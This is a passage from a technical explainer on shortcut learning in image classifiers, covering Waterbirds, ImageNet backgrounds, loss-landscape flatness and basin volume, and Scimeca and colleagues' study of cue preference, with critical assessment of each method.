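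Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. They compared ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. They ran both methods in three ways: until the network fitted the training data, with a strong penalty on large weights, and with training stopped early.

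| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until it fits the data | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The ordinary network that stopped early behaved much like a pure background rule. Training it until it fitted the data raised its worst-group test accuracy to 60.0%. By then it labelled every group in the training set perfectly, so Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to poor generalisation from the rare group. A network can apparently memorise a few dozen exceptions without learning enough about birds to handle new ones. It can therefore reach a training loss near zero and still rely on a shortcut, even when the training set contains counterexamples.

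Group DRO helped most when the penalty or early stopping prevented the network from fitting every image. Its practical drawback is that it needs a group label for every training image, so someone must first identify the shortcut.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on the original Waterbirds dataset and on a version with corrected labels. It also changes the mix of species within the rare groups, which notably lowers worst-group accuracy for most of the existing methods it compares. A high score on the original test set may therefore partly reflect its particular mix of species.

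Tsoy and Konstantinov rebuilt the dataset to compare networks trained on matching backgrounds with networks trained on random ones. In one version, about 97% of the training birds had the matching background, close to the original 95%. After fine-tuning (further training) from ImageNet weights on this version, ResNet-18 misclassified 8.5% of test birds on random backgrounds, compared with 2.1% when the training backgrounds were also random. For ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 3.7% and 0.8%. When nearly all the training backgrounds matched, ConvNeXt-T's error rose to 10.9%. ConvNeXt-T made fewer errors than ResNet-18 throughout, but training on matching backgrounds still increased its error several times over.

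### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Waterbirds contains a correlation that its makers added. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied how much networks use the backgrounds already present in ordinary photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made versions of the images with the object or the background removed or replaced.

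Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50% of images correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the missing object, because the region it was removed from remained recognisable. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, which suggests that size helps. Backgrounds predict the class in ImageNet, but not quite as well as the 40 to 50% implies.

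To measure how much networks depend on the background when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another image. The new background came from the same class in one test set and from a random class in the other. Both sets have the rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. They call this difference the *background gap*.

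One network trained on the full ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The background gap is the difference between the last two scores, 6.0 points. Without the same-class control, the whole 19.9-point drop from the original images would seem to be due to misleading backgrounds. Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on the full ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine broad classes alone. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why the ImageNet networks depended less on backgrounds, but training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more data for the same classes made almost no difference.

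The paper's best-known figure is that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background in the collection made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case result, and the network would make far fewer errors on backgrounds drawn at random. The most effective single insect background fooled the network on 52% of non-insect objects.

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on the random-background test by 17.3 points and almost closed the gap, but accuracy on the original images fell. Some of that fall is expected if the background is useful evidence. By the paper's estimate, the ordinary network needed the background to classify about 35% of the original images correctly.

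These figures come from 2020 networks, the best of which classified 80.0% of ImageNet correctly, so they are not reliable estimates for current systems. Among those networks, the more accurate ones tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone and less affected by misleading backgrounds. Comparing results on same-class and random backgrounds is still a sound way to separate the background's influence from the damage done by editing the image.

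### How the designs relate to real datasets

| What predicts the label | Example | How to break the link | Similar cases in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own position | 3s on the left, 7s on the right | Move the object | The coin at the end of the CoinRun level |
| The position of an added mark | The white square | Move or remove the mark | The metal token in hospital X-rays |
| The background | Waterbirds | Replace the background | Cows on grass |

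When the object's own position is the cue, the experimenter can move the object but cannot remove the cue. If the network then fails, it may be following position, or it may never have learned to recognise that shape in its new place. The swapped test helps to separate these explanations. A network that was only guessing would still get about half of the digits right, so a much lower score suggests that it is following position. This design can show that a network ties a class to a place, but it is poor evidence of how often real datasets contain such a link, because photographers and dataset designers usually put objects of every class near the middle.

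Adding a mark is the easiest of these designs to control, because the mark occupies its own pixels and the experimenter can move or remove it without changing the object. The mark also resembles the token and the surgical ink that misled medical networks. But the white square is the same in every image and predicts the class perfectly, while real marks vary in appearance, may be partly hidden and accompany the label only some of the time. An experiment with a perfectly predictive mark shows that a network can come to depend on marks, but not how strongly it will depend on a less reliable one. The X-ray token also had both a distinctive appearance and a distinctive position, and the transformer results above suggest that these need separate tests.

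Background experiments use images closest to ordinary photographs, but their results are harder to interpret. Cutting and pasting leaves traces, a new background may be unfamiliar as well as misleading, and the background can be legitimate evidence about the object. These experiments also provide little evidence about positional shortcuts. A filter that detects the texture of water responds to it anywhere in the image, and global pooling preserves that response. A perfectly translation-invariant network could therefore classify waterbirds by the water, and full convolution would not prevent this.

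### Where in the network the shortcut forms

A network that relies on a mark or a background may not have learned about the object, or it may have learned about the object without using that information. To distinguish these cases, Tsoy and Konstantinov built networks from parts trained on different data. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, from the one that receives the pixels to the final layer that produces the label. They then trained two networks side by side, one on skewed images, where the unintended cue nearly always matched the class, and the other on clean images, where the cue was random. The two networks could share some blocks. For example, the later blocks could learn from skewed images while receiving their input from earlier blocks that learned only from clean ones.

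They used this method to measure two things:

- *Encoding* is how much the error falls when the early blocks learn from clean images while the later blocks still learn from skewed ones. A large fall means that the early blocks had been making the unintended cue easy to use.
- *Forgetting* is how much of the extra error remains when the early blocks learn from skewed images but the later blocks learn from clean ones. If much of it remains, the early blocks no longer pass on enough information about the object.

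For the fine-tuned ResNet-18 with the strong digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, error on images with random digits was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. Training the first four blocks on clean images would remove about 85% of this 21.0-point increase and bring the error down to roughly 7.5%, even with the last two blocks still trained on skewed images. The fourth block accounted for 45.6% of the encoding, the largest share of any block, and the final layer for only 0.1%.

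Most of the forgetting happened in the final layer. When the first five blocks learned from skewed images and only the final layer learned from clean ones, the error was about 9.4%, so those blocks still passed on most of the information needed to recognise the object. The final layer accounted for 76.1% of the forgetting in this network, and for about 67% to 88% across all the fine-tuned networks with the strongest skews. The pattern was similar for Waterbirds and for a dataset of faces in which gender predicted hair colour.

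According to the paper's summary, shallow layers mainly encode the unintended cue and deep layers mainly forget the intended feature. The claim about deep layers is well supported, but the claim about shallow layers holds only for some transformers. In the convolutional networks, most of the encoding took place in the middle or later blocks. For Waterbirds, the fifth block of ResNet-18 had the largest share (35.4%). No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The dataset and the architecture together explained over 80% of the variation in where encoding took place, so a remedy aimed at particular layers would need adjusting for each case.

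These results also limit what one can infer from a network's predicted labels. A network may classify almost entirely by the background while its earlier layers still represent the object well. In the ResNet-18 example, a network that depended heavily on the shortcut had an error of 25.3%, and one that mostly used the object had an error of about 9.4%. The two networks differed only in the final layer, which contains a small share of the parameters.

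## What it means for a solution to be flat or its basin wide

One explanation for shortcuts is that solutions based on an easy cue, such as position, lie in wide, flat regions of the loss landscape, and that training is more likely to end in a wide region than a narrow one. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the network's parameters. Researchers use "flat" and "wide" for several different properties, and a solution can have one without the others.

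### Curvature, basin of attraction and volume

*Flatness* describes how slowly the loss rises near a solution. With a single parameter, one can measure it by the second derivative of the loss at the lowest point. With n parameters, the second derivatives form an n by n matrix called the *Hessian*, H. A small step δ away from a minimum θ* raises the loss by about

L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The *eigenvalues* of the Hessian, λ₁ to λₙ, are the curvatures of the loss along n perpendicular directions. A step of length t in direction i raises the loss by about ½λᵢt², so a large eigenvalue means a steep direction. Many papers measure *sharpness* by the largest eigenvalue, while others use the sum of the eigenvalues. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition. It gives an example of a solution that is as flat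 as possible by its largest eigenvalue but not by a scaled version of the sum.

The *basin of attraction* of a solution is the set of starting points from which training leads to that solution. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, borrow the concept from dynamical systems theory and define it for an idealised optimiser that moves continuously downhill. If the starting point is random, the probability of reaching a solution is the probability of starting in its basin.

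*Volume* is the share of parameter space that solutions of a given kind occupy, and it depends on how one measures that space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the probability that parameters drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution land in the region those solutions occupy. For the 3s and 7s, this would be the chance of getting a working position rule by picking every weight at random. The chance that training produces the rule depends instead on how many starting points lead to it.

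The terms are easy to mix up. *Perspective* (2017), a review of energy landscapes in physics and machine learning, uses "basin volume" to mean the size of the basin of attraction.

### A flat solution with a small basin

In a simple example, the loss has one parameter θ, which can start anywhere between −1 and 9. The loss has a shallow dip around θ = 0, where it equals 0.05θ², and rises to a ridge of height 0.05 at θ = 1. From the ridge, a long gentle slope leads down to a narrow hole at θ = 5, where the loss is 50(θ − 5)². The hole extends only about 0.03 to each side, and a similar slope leads down to it from θ = 9.

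| | Dip at θ = 0 | Hole at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative | 0.1 | 100 |
| Width of the region with loss below 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.028 |
| Basin of attraction | −1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Share of random starts that end there | 20% | 80% |

The dip is a thousand times flatter than the hole and about 32 times wider at a loss of 0.01, but four out of five random starts end in the hole. This can happen because curvature depends only on the loss very close to the solution, while the basin of attraction depends on where the ridges are, which may be far away.

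Researchers have found similar cases in physical and biological models. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) compares three systems with identical local stability but basins of different sizes. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) describes systems whose basin is largest at the point where local stability disappears.

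*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network with 136 weights. Along a one-dimensional path, the loss seemed to slope gently towards the best solution, but a random starting point had essentially no chance of falling in that solution's basin. Most of the other minima lay between 9.5 and 10.5 units from it. In 136 dimensions, a shell of that size has more than 10¹³⁸ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a region that looks wide along one path can fill a negligible fraction of the total volume.

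Basins can also have complicated shapes. In *Basins with tentacles* (2021), Zhang and Strogatz studied networks of coupled oscillators and found basins with long arms reaching across the whole space. According to *The tentacles landscape* (2026), studies of such systems place most of a basin's volume in these arms, far from the solution. The basins of neural networks may not have this shape, but measurements close to a solution cannot rule it out.

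Wu and colleagues trained two networks with four kinds of random initialisation, six times each, and every run reached a solution that did well on test images. This is direct evidence that the basins of such solutions cover nearly all the usual starting points. To explain it, they estimated the basins' sizes from the Hessian, reasoning that a large basin often goes with a flat valley. They acknowledge that this estimate is rough and that a better one would have to account for more than the solution's immediate neighbourhood.

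Kamber and Parhi explain that gradient descent with step size η cannot settle stably at a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. In the sketch, any step size above 0.02 would prevent gradient descent from settling in the hole, however many starting points lead there. It does not follow that real training prefers flat solutions for this reason.

### Estimating volume from curvature

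The quadratic approximation gives a simple estimate of the volume around a solution. Choose a small excess loss ε and consider all the parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. In direction i, the loss reaches this limit when ½λᵢt² = ε, at a distance of √(2ε/λᵢ). The region is therefore an ellipsoid with these distances as its semi-axes, and its volume is

V(ε) ≈ Cₙ (2ε)^(n/2) (λ₁λ₂ … λₙ)^(−1/2)

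where Cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For a fixed ε, the volume is proportional to the product of the eigenvalues to the power −1/2.

With one parameter, halving the eigenvalue makes the region √2 (about 1.41) times as wide. With 100 parameters, halving every eigenvalue widens the region by the same factor in all 100 directions, which multiplies its volume by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With a million parameters, lowering every eigenvalue by 1% would multiply the volume by more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

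Small differences in flatness could therefore produce enormous differences in volume, which makes volume an attractive explanation. But small errors in the eigenvalues could distort the volume estimate just as much. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) also stresses that such an estimate is local and assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss around the minimum.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimates basin volume without the quadratic approximation. The method moves away from the solution in many random directions, records how far it can go in each before the loss passes a threshold, and calculates a volume from these distances. It counts only points that can be reached from the solution along a straight line of low loss, so it underestimates the volume of a curved valley.

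### Zero eigenvalues and singular learning theory

If any eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume. This is a serious problem for neural networks because, as Wu and colleagues observed, most of their eigenvalues are close to zero at a solution. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying only the largest eigenvalues, but this leaves out the directions in which the region is widest.

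If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss may be constant in that direction, or it may rise more slowly than a quadratic. For example, the loss θ⁴ has a second derivative of zero at θ = 0, but the region where the loss is below ε has a finite width of 2ε^(1/4).

*Singular learning theory*, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the product of eigenvalues with the rate at which the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. Within a bounded part of parameter space, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^q, where q is the *learning coefficient*. An ordinary quadratic minimum in n dimensions has q = n/2, as in the formula above, while the one-dimensional loss θ⁴ has q = 1/4. A direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing to q. When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the low-loss region shrinks by a factor of 100 for θ² but only by a factor of 10 for θ⁴. At very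 small ε, solutions with a lower learning coefficient therefore have more volume.

The theory describes a limit, and real training may stop far from it. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a two-layer network with 256 parameters that has to output zero for every input. The Hessian is zero at the solution the essay examines, so its eigenvalues are useless, but the theory gives q = 64. A quadratic minimum with the same number of parameters would have q = 128. The essay calculates that a measured exponent would reach 64 only with astronomically large amounts of data. With realistic amounts, the exponent is lower because many directions affect the loss too little to matter. The learning coefficient is a sound replacement for the formula in the limit, but it doesn't by itself give the volume at the loss where training ends.

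### The same function, fifty times sharper

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, which is that sharpness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = abx  and  L = (ab − 1)²/2

The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and the model then returns x unchanged. At such a solution, the second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the function is the same. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.005 at the first solution and to 0.5 at the second.

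The same thing happens in networks of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling a unit's input doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue at practically any minimum arbitrarily large.

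They also prove that around every non-trivial minimum of such a network, the region where the excess loss stays below a fixed threshold has infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure. In the example, the loss is below ε when ab lies within s = √(2ε) of 1. For a given a, b can vary over a range of width 2s/a. Integrating this width from a = 1 to a = A gives an area of 2s ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

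A raw comparison of sharpness therefore proves little about shortcuts. If a network that uses the position rule turned out flatter than one that uses the shape rule, rescaling their layers could reverse the result without changing any predicted label.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

Wu and colleagues reply that training starts with small weights and usually ends at solutions with small weights, so the artificially sharp ones hardly matter. In the example, a = b = 1 is among the solutions with the smallest weights, while a = 10, b = 0.1 is not. This defence is reasonable for comparing networks trained from the same kind of starting weights, but it makes flatness depend on the training setup as well as the rule.

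Another reply is to measure changes in each weight relative to its size. In the example, this means multiplying the second derivative for a by a² and the one for b by b². The sum is a²b² + b²a² = 2 at every solution, so the difference between 2 and 100.01 disappears. The measures used in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) include *Relative Flatness*, which combines weights and second derivatives in a similar way.

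A measure that ignores scale still requires a choice of how to measure distance between parameter settings. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that if one applies any such choice consistently, the result doesn't depend on how one writes the parameters. But the choice can determine whether a flat or a sharp minimum is preferable. For instance, a sharp minimum is better for estimating the parameters accurately, because it leaves less uncertainty about their values.

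*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues for the Fisher information metric, a natural choice that measures how much a step changes the model's predicted probabilities. The metric has a good mathematical justification, but it gives zero length to any movement along the curve ab = 1, because the predictions do not change there. Calculating a volume with it would require an extra rule for these directions.

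Even with scale-free measures, flatter solutions do not always perform better. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that standard techniques for improving generalisation often led to solutions that were sharper by these measures, and that the sharper networks often performed better.

For the wide-basin explanation, the most useful reply is to measure the volume of a whole rule, such as the position rule, as the total probability that a fixed distribution assigns to all parameter settings that compute it. This total is finite, and rescaling only moves a network from one of these settings to another. The result still depends on the distribution. For example, a standard Gaussian is about 10²¹ times as dense at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, while the density of a wider Gaussian would differ less between the two points.

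### Why a position rule might leave more parameters free

The wide-basin explanation must also explain why the position rule would be flatter than the shape rule. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) suggests that networks in general may leave more of their parameters free when they discard information about their inputs.

In a linear model, each training example imposes one equation on the parameters. With N parameters and k independent equations, there are N − k independent directions in which the parameters can change without affecting any training output. The same count applies to small changes in a neural network, where each equation depends on the *gradient* of the output for one image, the list of numbers giving the output's sensitivity to each parameter. To a first approximation, a small change perpendicular to all these gradients leaves the training outputs unchanged.

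At a solution that fits every image exactly, with the squared errors added up as the loss, the Hessian is

H = 2(g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + g_k g_kᵀ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i. Each free direction therefore has an eigenvalue of zero.

Suppose a network with 5,000 parameters returns one number for each of 1,000 images of 3s and 7s. If all 1,000 gradients are independent, they leave 4,000 free directions. Now suppose an early layer reduces each image to "left" or "right". The later layers then receive one input for all the 3s and another for all the 7s, so their gradients are the same within each class. If the full gradients also took only two values, they would leave 4,998 free directions. A shape rule would have to preserve more detail through more layers, so it should have more independent gradients and fewer free directions.

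The figure of 4,998 is an idealised limit, because the first layer's gradients depend on the pixels. In the two-layer network that Wu and colleagues analyse, the gradient for a hidden unit's input weights is the image multiplied by a number. Two different 3s on the left therefore have different gradients, even if the network treats them identically afterwards. If the images vary enough, the number of free directions could fall back towards 4,000.

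The exception is a unit whose output stays the same when its input changes slightly, such as a ReLU unit with a negative input. The multiplying number is then zero, and so is the first-layer gradient. But the output of the simple left-minus-right detector does change, because it depends on the amount of ink in the digit. A later unit would have to turn this varying output into a fixed "left" or "right", and the detector's gradients would vanish only if the later unit did not respond to the variation at all.

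### Objections to the information-loss argument

In practice, a position rule is more likely to have many small eigenvalues than many zero ones, so counting free directions is not enough. Lucius Bushnaq makes the related point in a comment on Hebbar's post that once the parameters have a probability distribution, the widths of the other directions can matter a lot. The two counts above differ by 998 directions. If the shape rule's region were half as wide as the position rule's in each of these directions, and equally wide in all others, the position rule would have about 10³⁰⁰ times the volume. If the shape rule's region were 99.9% as wide in each, the position rule would have only 2.7 times the volume.

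A zero eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee that the parameters can move in the corresponding direction without making the output wrong. If a model's output is θ² and the target is 0, the gradient is zero at θ = 0, but every other value of θ gives the wrong output. Hebbar accepts that dependent gradients often come with extra free directions but don't guarantee them.

Another commenter, carboniferous_umbraculum, objects that the mathematics consists of standard facts about smooth functions, so it would be surprising if it led to a substantial discovery about deep learning. The commenter adds that "information loss" may be little more than another name for dependent gradients. These objections are also fair when the argument is applied to shortcuts. A network with a perfect shape rule gives every 3 the same output, so it also discards the differences between one 3 and another. The argument favours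 position only if a network that relies on position discards more information than one that relies on shape, or discards it earlier, and this has to be shown for the network in question.

Hebbar names other things the count omits, including the number of separate sets of solutions and their distance from the origin. If a shape rule had far more separate sets of solutions than a position rule, it could have the larger total volume even if each set left fewer parameters free.

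He also assumes that, other things being equal, a solution set with more free directions attracts training from a larger region, which connects flatness to the basin of attraction. His early experiments did not support this assumption. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of free directions did not seem to predict well which solution training would find. In further tests on very small datasets, adding parameters made training less likely to find a solution with extra free directions. Hebbar guesses that larger networks have more of the less flat solutions. He reports these results without figures, so they are weak evidence against the argument, but they are the only tests he offers.

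## Which of several equally good cues a network chooses

Hebbar tested the wide-basin idea only on very small networks and datasets. For image classifiers, the main experimental support comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, in which Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on images with several equally predictive cues and recorded which cue each network followed. After examining the loss landscape around solutions that follow each cue, they conclude that solutions using the favoured cues are flatter, have wider basins of attraction and are far more abundant in parameter space.

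### The diagonal dataset and the off-diagonal test

The 3s and 7s have two cues with two classes each. Scimeca and colleagues extend this design to K cues with L classes each. In their illustration, objects vary in scale, shape and colour, and each cue has three classes, numbered 1 to 3. The training images show only objects whose three numbers agree, so label 1 always goes with scale 1, shape 1 and colour 1. Each cue therefore predicts the label perfectly.

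This diagonal dataset contains three of the 27 possible combinations. The other 24 reveal which cue a trained network uses. For example, a small blue triangle has scale 1, shape 2 and colour 3, so the label 1 would indicate that the network follows scale, 2 that it follows shape, and 3 that it follows colour. The researchers named the procedure after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards.

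The score for cue k is its *unbiased accuracy*. The test uses all the combinations in equal numbers and counts a label as correct if it matches the class of cue k:

acc_k = (1/L^K) × (sum over all combinations of the probability that the label matches cue k)

A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour. Its labels also match the shape whenever the colour and shape numbers agree, which happens in 9 of the 27 combinations (three matching pairs, each at three scales). In general, with K cues that each take L values, any two cues agree in L^(K−1) of the L^K combinations, so a network that follows only one cue scores 1/L on every other.

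If the colour score is slightly below 100%, the other scores can exceed 1/L by at most the shortfall. With three classes and a colour score of 94%, for example, no other cue can score above 39.3%. The ranking of the other cues therefore depends on small differences when one cue dominates.

### What the networks followed

The first dataset was DSprites, which shows simple symbols, such as squares and ellipses, on a black background. It contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, for a total of 737,280 images. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, which raised the total to 2,949,120, and merged orientations that look the same, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. They used three classes each of colour, scale, shape and orientation.

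The second dataset was UTKFace, which has 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Its gender label has two values, so they reduced the other cues to two classes as well.

The researchers trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a small vision transformer, ten times each with different random starting weights. On DSprites, all three had an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on the other cues, as a pure colour rule would. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale became dominant and the ranking of the remaining cues stayed the same. This result is better evidence for the order of the lower-ranked cues than the small differences seen when colour is present.

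On the face images, all three architectures favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and age. Scimeca and colleagues interpret this as reliance on skin colour and warn that training can favour a socially harmful cue even when other cues in the data are equally useful.

However, no single labelled cue fully explained how the networks classified faces. They classified diagonal images perfectly, but their unbiased accuracy was well below 100% for every cue. The paper suggests that they used another cue that nobody had labelled, but a combination of the labelled cues could produce a similar result. With two classes per cue, a network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would label every diagonal image correctly, because all three cues agree on those images. Over all eight combinations, the vote would match each cue 75% of the time. Unequal scores would need a more complicated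 mixture, but scores below 100% on every cue do not by themselves show that an unlabelled cue exists.

### Building solutions that follow the other cues

Training on diagonal images rarely produces a network that follows orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues made an orientation solution to examine by training ResNet20 on all combinations of the cues, with orientation as the label. This network also solves the diagonal task, because its training data includes the diagonal images, whose labels are the same under every cue. They made the colour solution in the same way, with colour as the label, so that both networks had the same amount of training data.

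The solutions for each pure cue are a subset of the solutions to the diagonal task. These subsets cannot overlap, because the cues require different labels off the diagonal. They also exclude solutions that mix cues. The networks trained on diagonal faces seem to have mixed cues or used something else, so measurements around a pure ethnicity solution describe a kind of network that ordinary training on these faces apparently did not produce.

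Finding the solutions by training on other data also complicates the comparison of flatness. Separating orientations is harder than separating colours, so a network trained to do it may end with larger weights or a less complete fit. Either could make the loss steep around its solution, even if flatter orientation solutions exist elsewhere. The comparison is fair in the amount of data, but training on the diagonal task would not reach either set of solutions in the same way.

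### Loss surfaces along random directions

For the first of the three landscape measurements, Scimeca and colleagues moved the weights of a ResNet20 solution along two random directions in parameter space and plotted the loss on diagonal images at each point. The surface around the colour solution was wide and fairly flat, while the orientation solution lay in a narrower, steeper valley. On faces, the surface around the ethnicity solution was only slightly flatter than the one around the age solution.

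Two directions cover very little of such a large space, so the paper's appendix adds a numerical estimate. It averages the rise in loss over 100 random directions r of length 1:

(average of L(θ + εr) − L(θ)) / ε²

The first-order slopes average to zero because r and −r are equally likely, so for a small distance ε, the result is about half the average eigenvalue of the Hessian.

On DSprites, this estimate rose quickly with distance from the orientation solution and was smoother for the other cues. On the faces, the surface was steeper around the gender solution than around the age or ethnicity solutions. The networks had favoured gender over age even though the age solution was flatter.

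The average eigenvalue is also a poor guide to volume, which depends on the product of the eigenvalues. Suppose one solution has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 and another has two eigenvalues of 10. The first has about five times the average curvature, but by the quadratic formula its low-loss region is ten times as large, because the product is 1 for the first solution and 100 for the second. The plots and the average curvature therefore cannot establish that colour solutions are more abundant.

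### Retraining from perturbed solutions

Second, Scimeca and colleagues measure the size of each cue's basin of attraction. They start from a solution that follows a known cue, add a random vector v to its weights, retrain the network for 50 passes through the data, and test which cue it now follows. They take the length of v at which the network stops following the original cue as the basin's size.

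Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even after large perturbations. Those that began near a shape, scale or orientation solution gradually switched to colour as the perturbation grew. The measured order was colour, shape, scale and orientation. On the faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, which matches the networks' preferences, but the retrained networks did not settle on a clear cue within 50 passes.

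Of the three measurements, this one tests the claim about basins most directly, because it runs training instead of inferring the outcome from local curvature. But a large enough perturbation outweighs the original weights and leaves the network close to a random start. Networks trained from random starts had already learned to use colour on the diagonal task, so the same result after a large perturbation adds little. The useful new information is how large a perturbation the other solutions can take before training stops returning to them.

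This distance, like sharpness, depends on the scale of the weights, so the same perturbation does not test two solutions equally if their weights differ in size. A perturbation also damages the network's outputs, which retraining then repairs. If learning colour is the quickest way to reduce the loss again, networks will switch to colour however wide the region around the original solution is.

### Paths between solutions

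For the third measurement, Scimeca and colleagues connected a solution for a favoured cue, θ_p, to one for a less favoured cue, θ_a. They used a curve with an adjustable middle point θ_m:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_p + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ_a

The curve runs from the first solution at t = 0 to the second at t = 1. Training θ_m kept the loss on diagonal images near zero along the whole curve, so every point on it solves the diagonal task, but somewhere along it the network must switch from one cue to the other.

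This change usually happened once and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks followed colour until close to the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, they also followed ethnicity for longer than gender. Scimeca and colleagues use the relative lengths of these segments to estimate how common each kind of solution is.

However, a region that takes up more of a path can still have a smaller volume. In a space of 100 dimensions, for example, one region might extend 9 units along the path and 0.9 units in each of the other 99 directions, while another extends 1 unit in every direction. The first takes up 90% of the path, but its volume is 9 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.0003, compared with 1 for the second.

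The result also depends on the choice of path. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) show that in a sufficiently large network, a continuous low-loss path connects any two solutions, even if they use different cues. They found simple curved paths between networks that use different cues, but no straight ones, and note that the curve depends on the data used to find it. With a different middle point, the change of cue could occur elsewhere on the path. Estimating abundance would require sampling the solution set in many directions under a stated measure of volume.

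### Estimating the complexity of a cue

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preferences by the complexity of the cues. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They define a cue's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest model that predicts its labels with a loss below a small limit. They argue that simple functions occupy more of a network's parameter space, so training is more likely to find them.

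No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The researchers therefore trained ResNet20s with different numbers of channels and looked for the smallest one that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. They used its number of parameters as the estimate:

| Cue on DSprites | ResNet20's preference | Size of measured basin | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1st | 1,200 |
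| Scale | 2nd | 3rd | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3rd | 2nd | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4th | 4th | More than 273,000 |

The complexity ranking matches the networks' preferences exactly, but the ranking by measured basin size does not. Shape has a larger measured basin than scale, yet networks follow scale. The paper says that the basins "largely" follow the preferences, which is fair for the ranking as a whole, but this exception is a problem for the wide-basin explanation.

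The basin measurement is rough, so one reversed pair is not enough to reject the explanation. The agreement with complexity is also limited evidence, because it covers only four cues, and a random ordering of four would match the preferences one time in 24. The paper gives no complexity estimates for the face cues, where the preference for gender over age could have been another test.

The estimates are coarse. The first three increase by a factor of about four each time, and doubling the channels of a convolutional network increases its parameters by roughly the same factor. This suggests that the researchers doubled the number of channels at each step. If so, the smallest sufficient network could be considerably smaller than the estimate. For the orientation cue, even the largest network they tried did not reach the limit. A standard ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, so the orientation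 solution in the landscape measurements may not have fitted its labels completely. That could account for some of the steepness around it.

A detector with many parameters can also have a short description. The left-minus-right detector for the 3s and 7s has 1,568 weights, more than the 1,200 parameters needed for colour, yet one short instruction specifies them all. The estimates measure how large a ResNet20 must be to learn each cue. That size is relevant to which cue ResNet20 follows, but it may not be the right measure for a fully connected network or a transformer.

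### Repeating the test with 100 networks

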